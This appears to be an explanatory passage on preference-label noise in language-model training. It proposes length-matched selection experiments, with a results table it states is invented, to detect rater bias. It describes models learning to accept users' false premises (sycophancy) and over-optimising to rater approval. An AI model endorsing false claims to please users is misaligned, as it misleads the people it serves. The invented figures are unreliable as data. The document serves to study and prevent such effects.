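Researchers can measure the harm from wrong labels by adding a known number of them. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) treated a large reward model's judgements as correct. They made between 5% and 50% of the labels wrong, trained a small model on the resulting data with DPO, and measured how often its answers beat those of the model they started from.

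When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, each additional 10 percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Even with 45% of the labels wrong, the trained model won more than half the time. At 50%, where the labels contain no information, training made the model slightly worse. Dropping the least certain pairs helped with some kinds of label noise, but stronger penalties for moving away from the original model generally did not help.

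These results are encouraging about careless mistakes, but the errors in the experiment did not favour any particular feature, whereas a shared bias would. Suppose that in 100 of 1,000 pairs, one answer endorses a user's false claim and the other corrects it. If 10% of all labels are wrong at random, about 90 of those 100 will still favour the correction. If raters make all their mistakes on those 100 pairs, the error rate is still 10%, but every label on those pairs trains the model to endorse false claims.

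### A test with four training sets

A developer could find out what its own ratings contribute by training separate copies of the same model on four sets of equal size from one pool of rated answers. The first set is random, the second contains the longest answers, and the third contains the top-rated ones. The fourth contains top-rated answers matched for length to the random set. The developer builds it by sorting the pool into length bands and taking the top-rated answers from each band, in the same proportions as in the random set.

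The experiments above suggest that the developer should draw several random sets, because the averages from Xia and colleagues' five draws differed by as much as 2.4 points. The developer should also tune the training settings separately for each set. Because the longest answers contain more text, the developer should also train on a larger random set that matches their token count.

A comparison of stricter and looser selection should keep the amount of data the same. Chen and colleagues compared cutoffs that kept 39,000 and 9,000 examples, so the strictness and the amount of data changed together. With a pool of 100,000 rated answers, a developer could instead train one model on the top 1%, which is 1,000 answers, and another on 1,000 answers drawn at random from the top 10%.

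Raters from the original pool should judge the trained models, to show what the developer would have concluded from them alone. The other measures should not depend on those raters:

- **Factual accuracy** on questions with known answers.
- **Blind expert review**, in which specialists with access to sources compare answers without knowing which model wrote them.
- **Agreement with false premises**, using prompts such as "Why did Einstein fail maths at school?" (he didn't). Some prompts should have true premises, so that a model can't do well by contradicting everyone.

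The results below are invented. The win rates are against the model trained on the random set, and each figure is an average over several training runs.

| Training set | Original raters' win rate | Experts' win rate | Factual accuracy | Accepts false premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | – | 60% | 20% |
| Longest 10% | 62% | 51% | 60% | 20% |
| Top-rated 10% | 66% | 57% | 64% | 28% |
| Top-rated 10%, matched for length | 58% | 57% | 64% | 28% |
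| Top-rated 1% | 72% | 52% | 59% | 40% |
| Top-rated 1%, matched for length | 64% | 52% | 59% | 40% |

If experts compare 500 pairs of answers, a win rate within about 4 points of 50% could easily be due to chance. The win rates of 51% and 52% in the experts' comparisons are therefore not clear evidence of an improvement over random selection, but the win rate of 57% is.

The original raters prefer the model trained on the longest answers, but the experts don't, and the model is no more accurate. So these raters favour longer answers even though the extra length doesn't improve them. If the experts had also preferred this model, length would have been a real advantage, and the developer could have selected for it without paying for ratings.

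Training on the top-rated 10% of the data improved the model. Matching for length lowered its win rate with the original raters from 66% to 58%, so length accounted for half of the model's lead over 50%. The experts' win rate and the accuracy stayed the same, so the ratings had identified something useful besides length. If matching had brought every measure back to the random model's level, the ratings would have been no more useful to the developer than a word count.

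But the same selection made the model more willing to accept false premises, whether or not the answers were matched for length, apparently because the raters reward agreement. The experts' overall preference would not show this effect if few of their prompts contained a false premise, so the effect needs a separate test.

With the top 1%, the original raters' approval rises again, but the experts' preference and accuracy fall back to about the random model's level, as in the over-optimisation curves. A developer that relied on its raters would choose the top 1% and get the model that most often accepts false premises. The top 10% does better on the other measures, so the developer should use that set after removing answers that endorse false claims. It should then retrain the model and repeat all the tests, because removing those answers could have side effects.

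If experts showed no preference between the models and all were equally accurate, the developer could choose training answers at random and save the cost of rating them. If experts preferred the model trained on the top-rated answers but it was no more accurate than the others, its answers might be clearer, or the experts might have been swayed by style, as Gudibande and colleagues' crowdworkers were. Checking every factual claim in a sample of the answers the experts preferred would help to show which.
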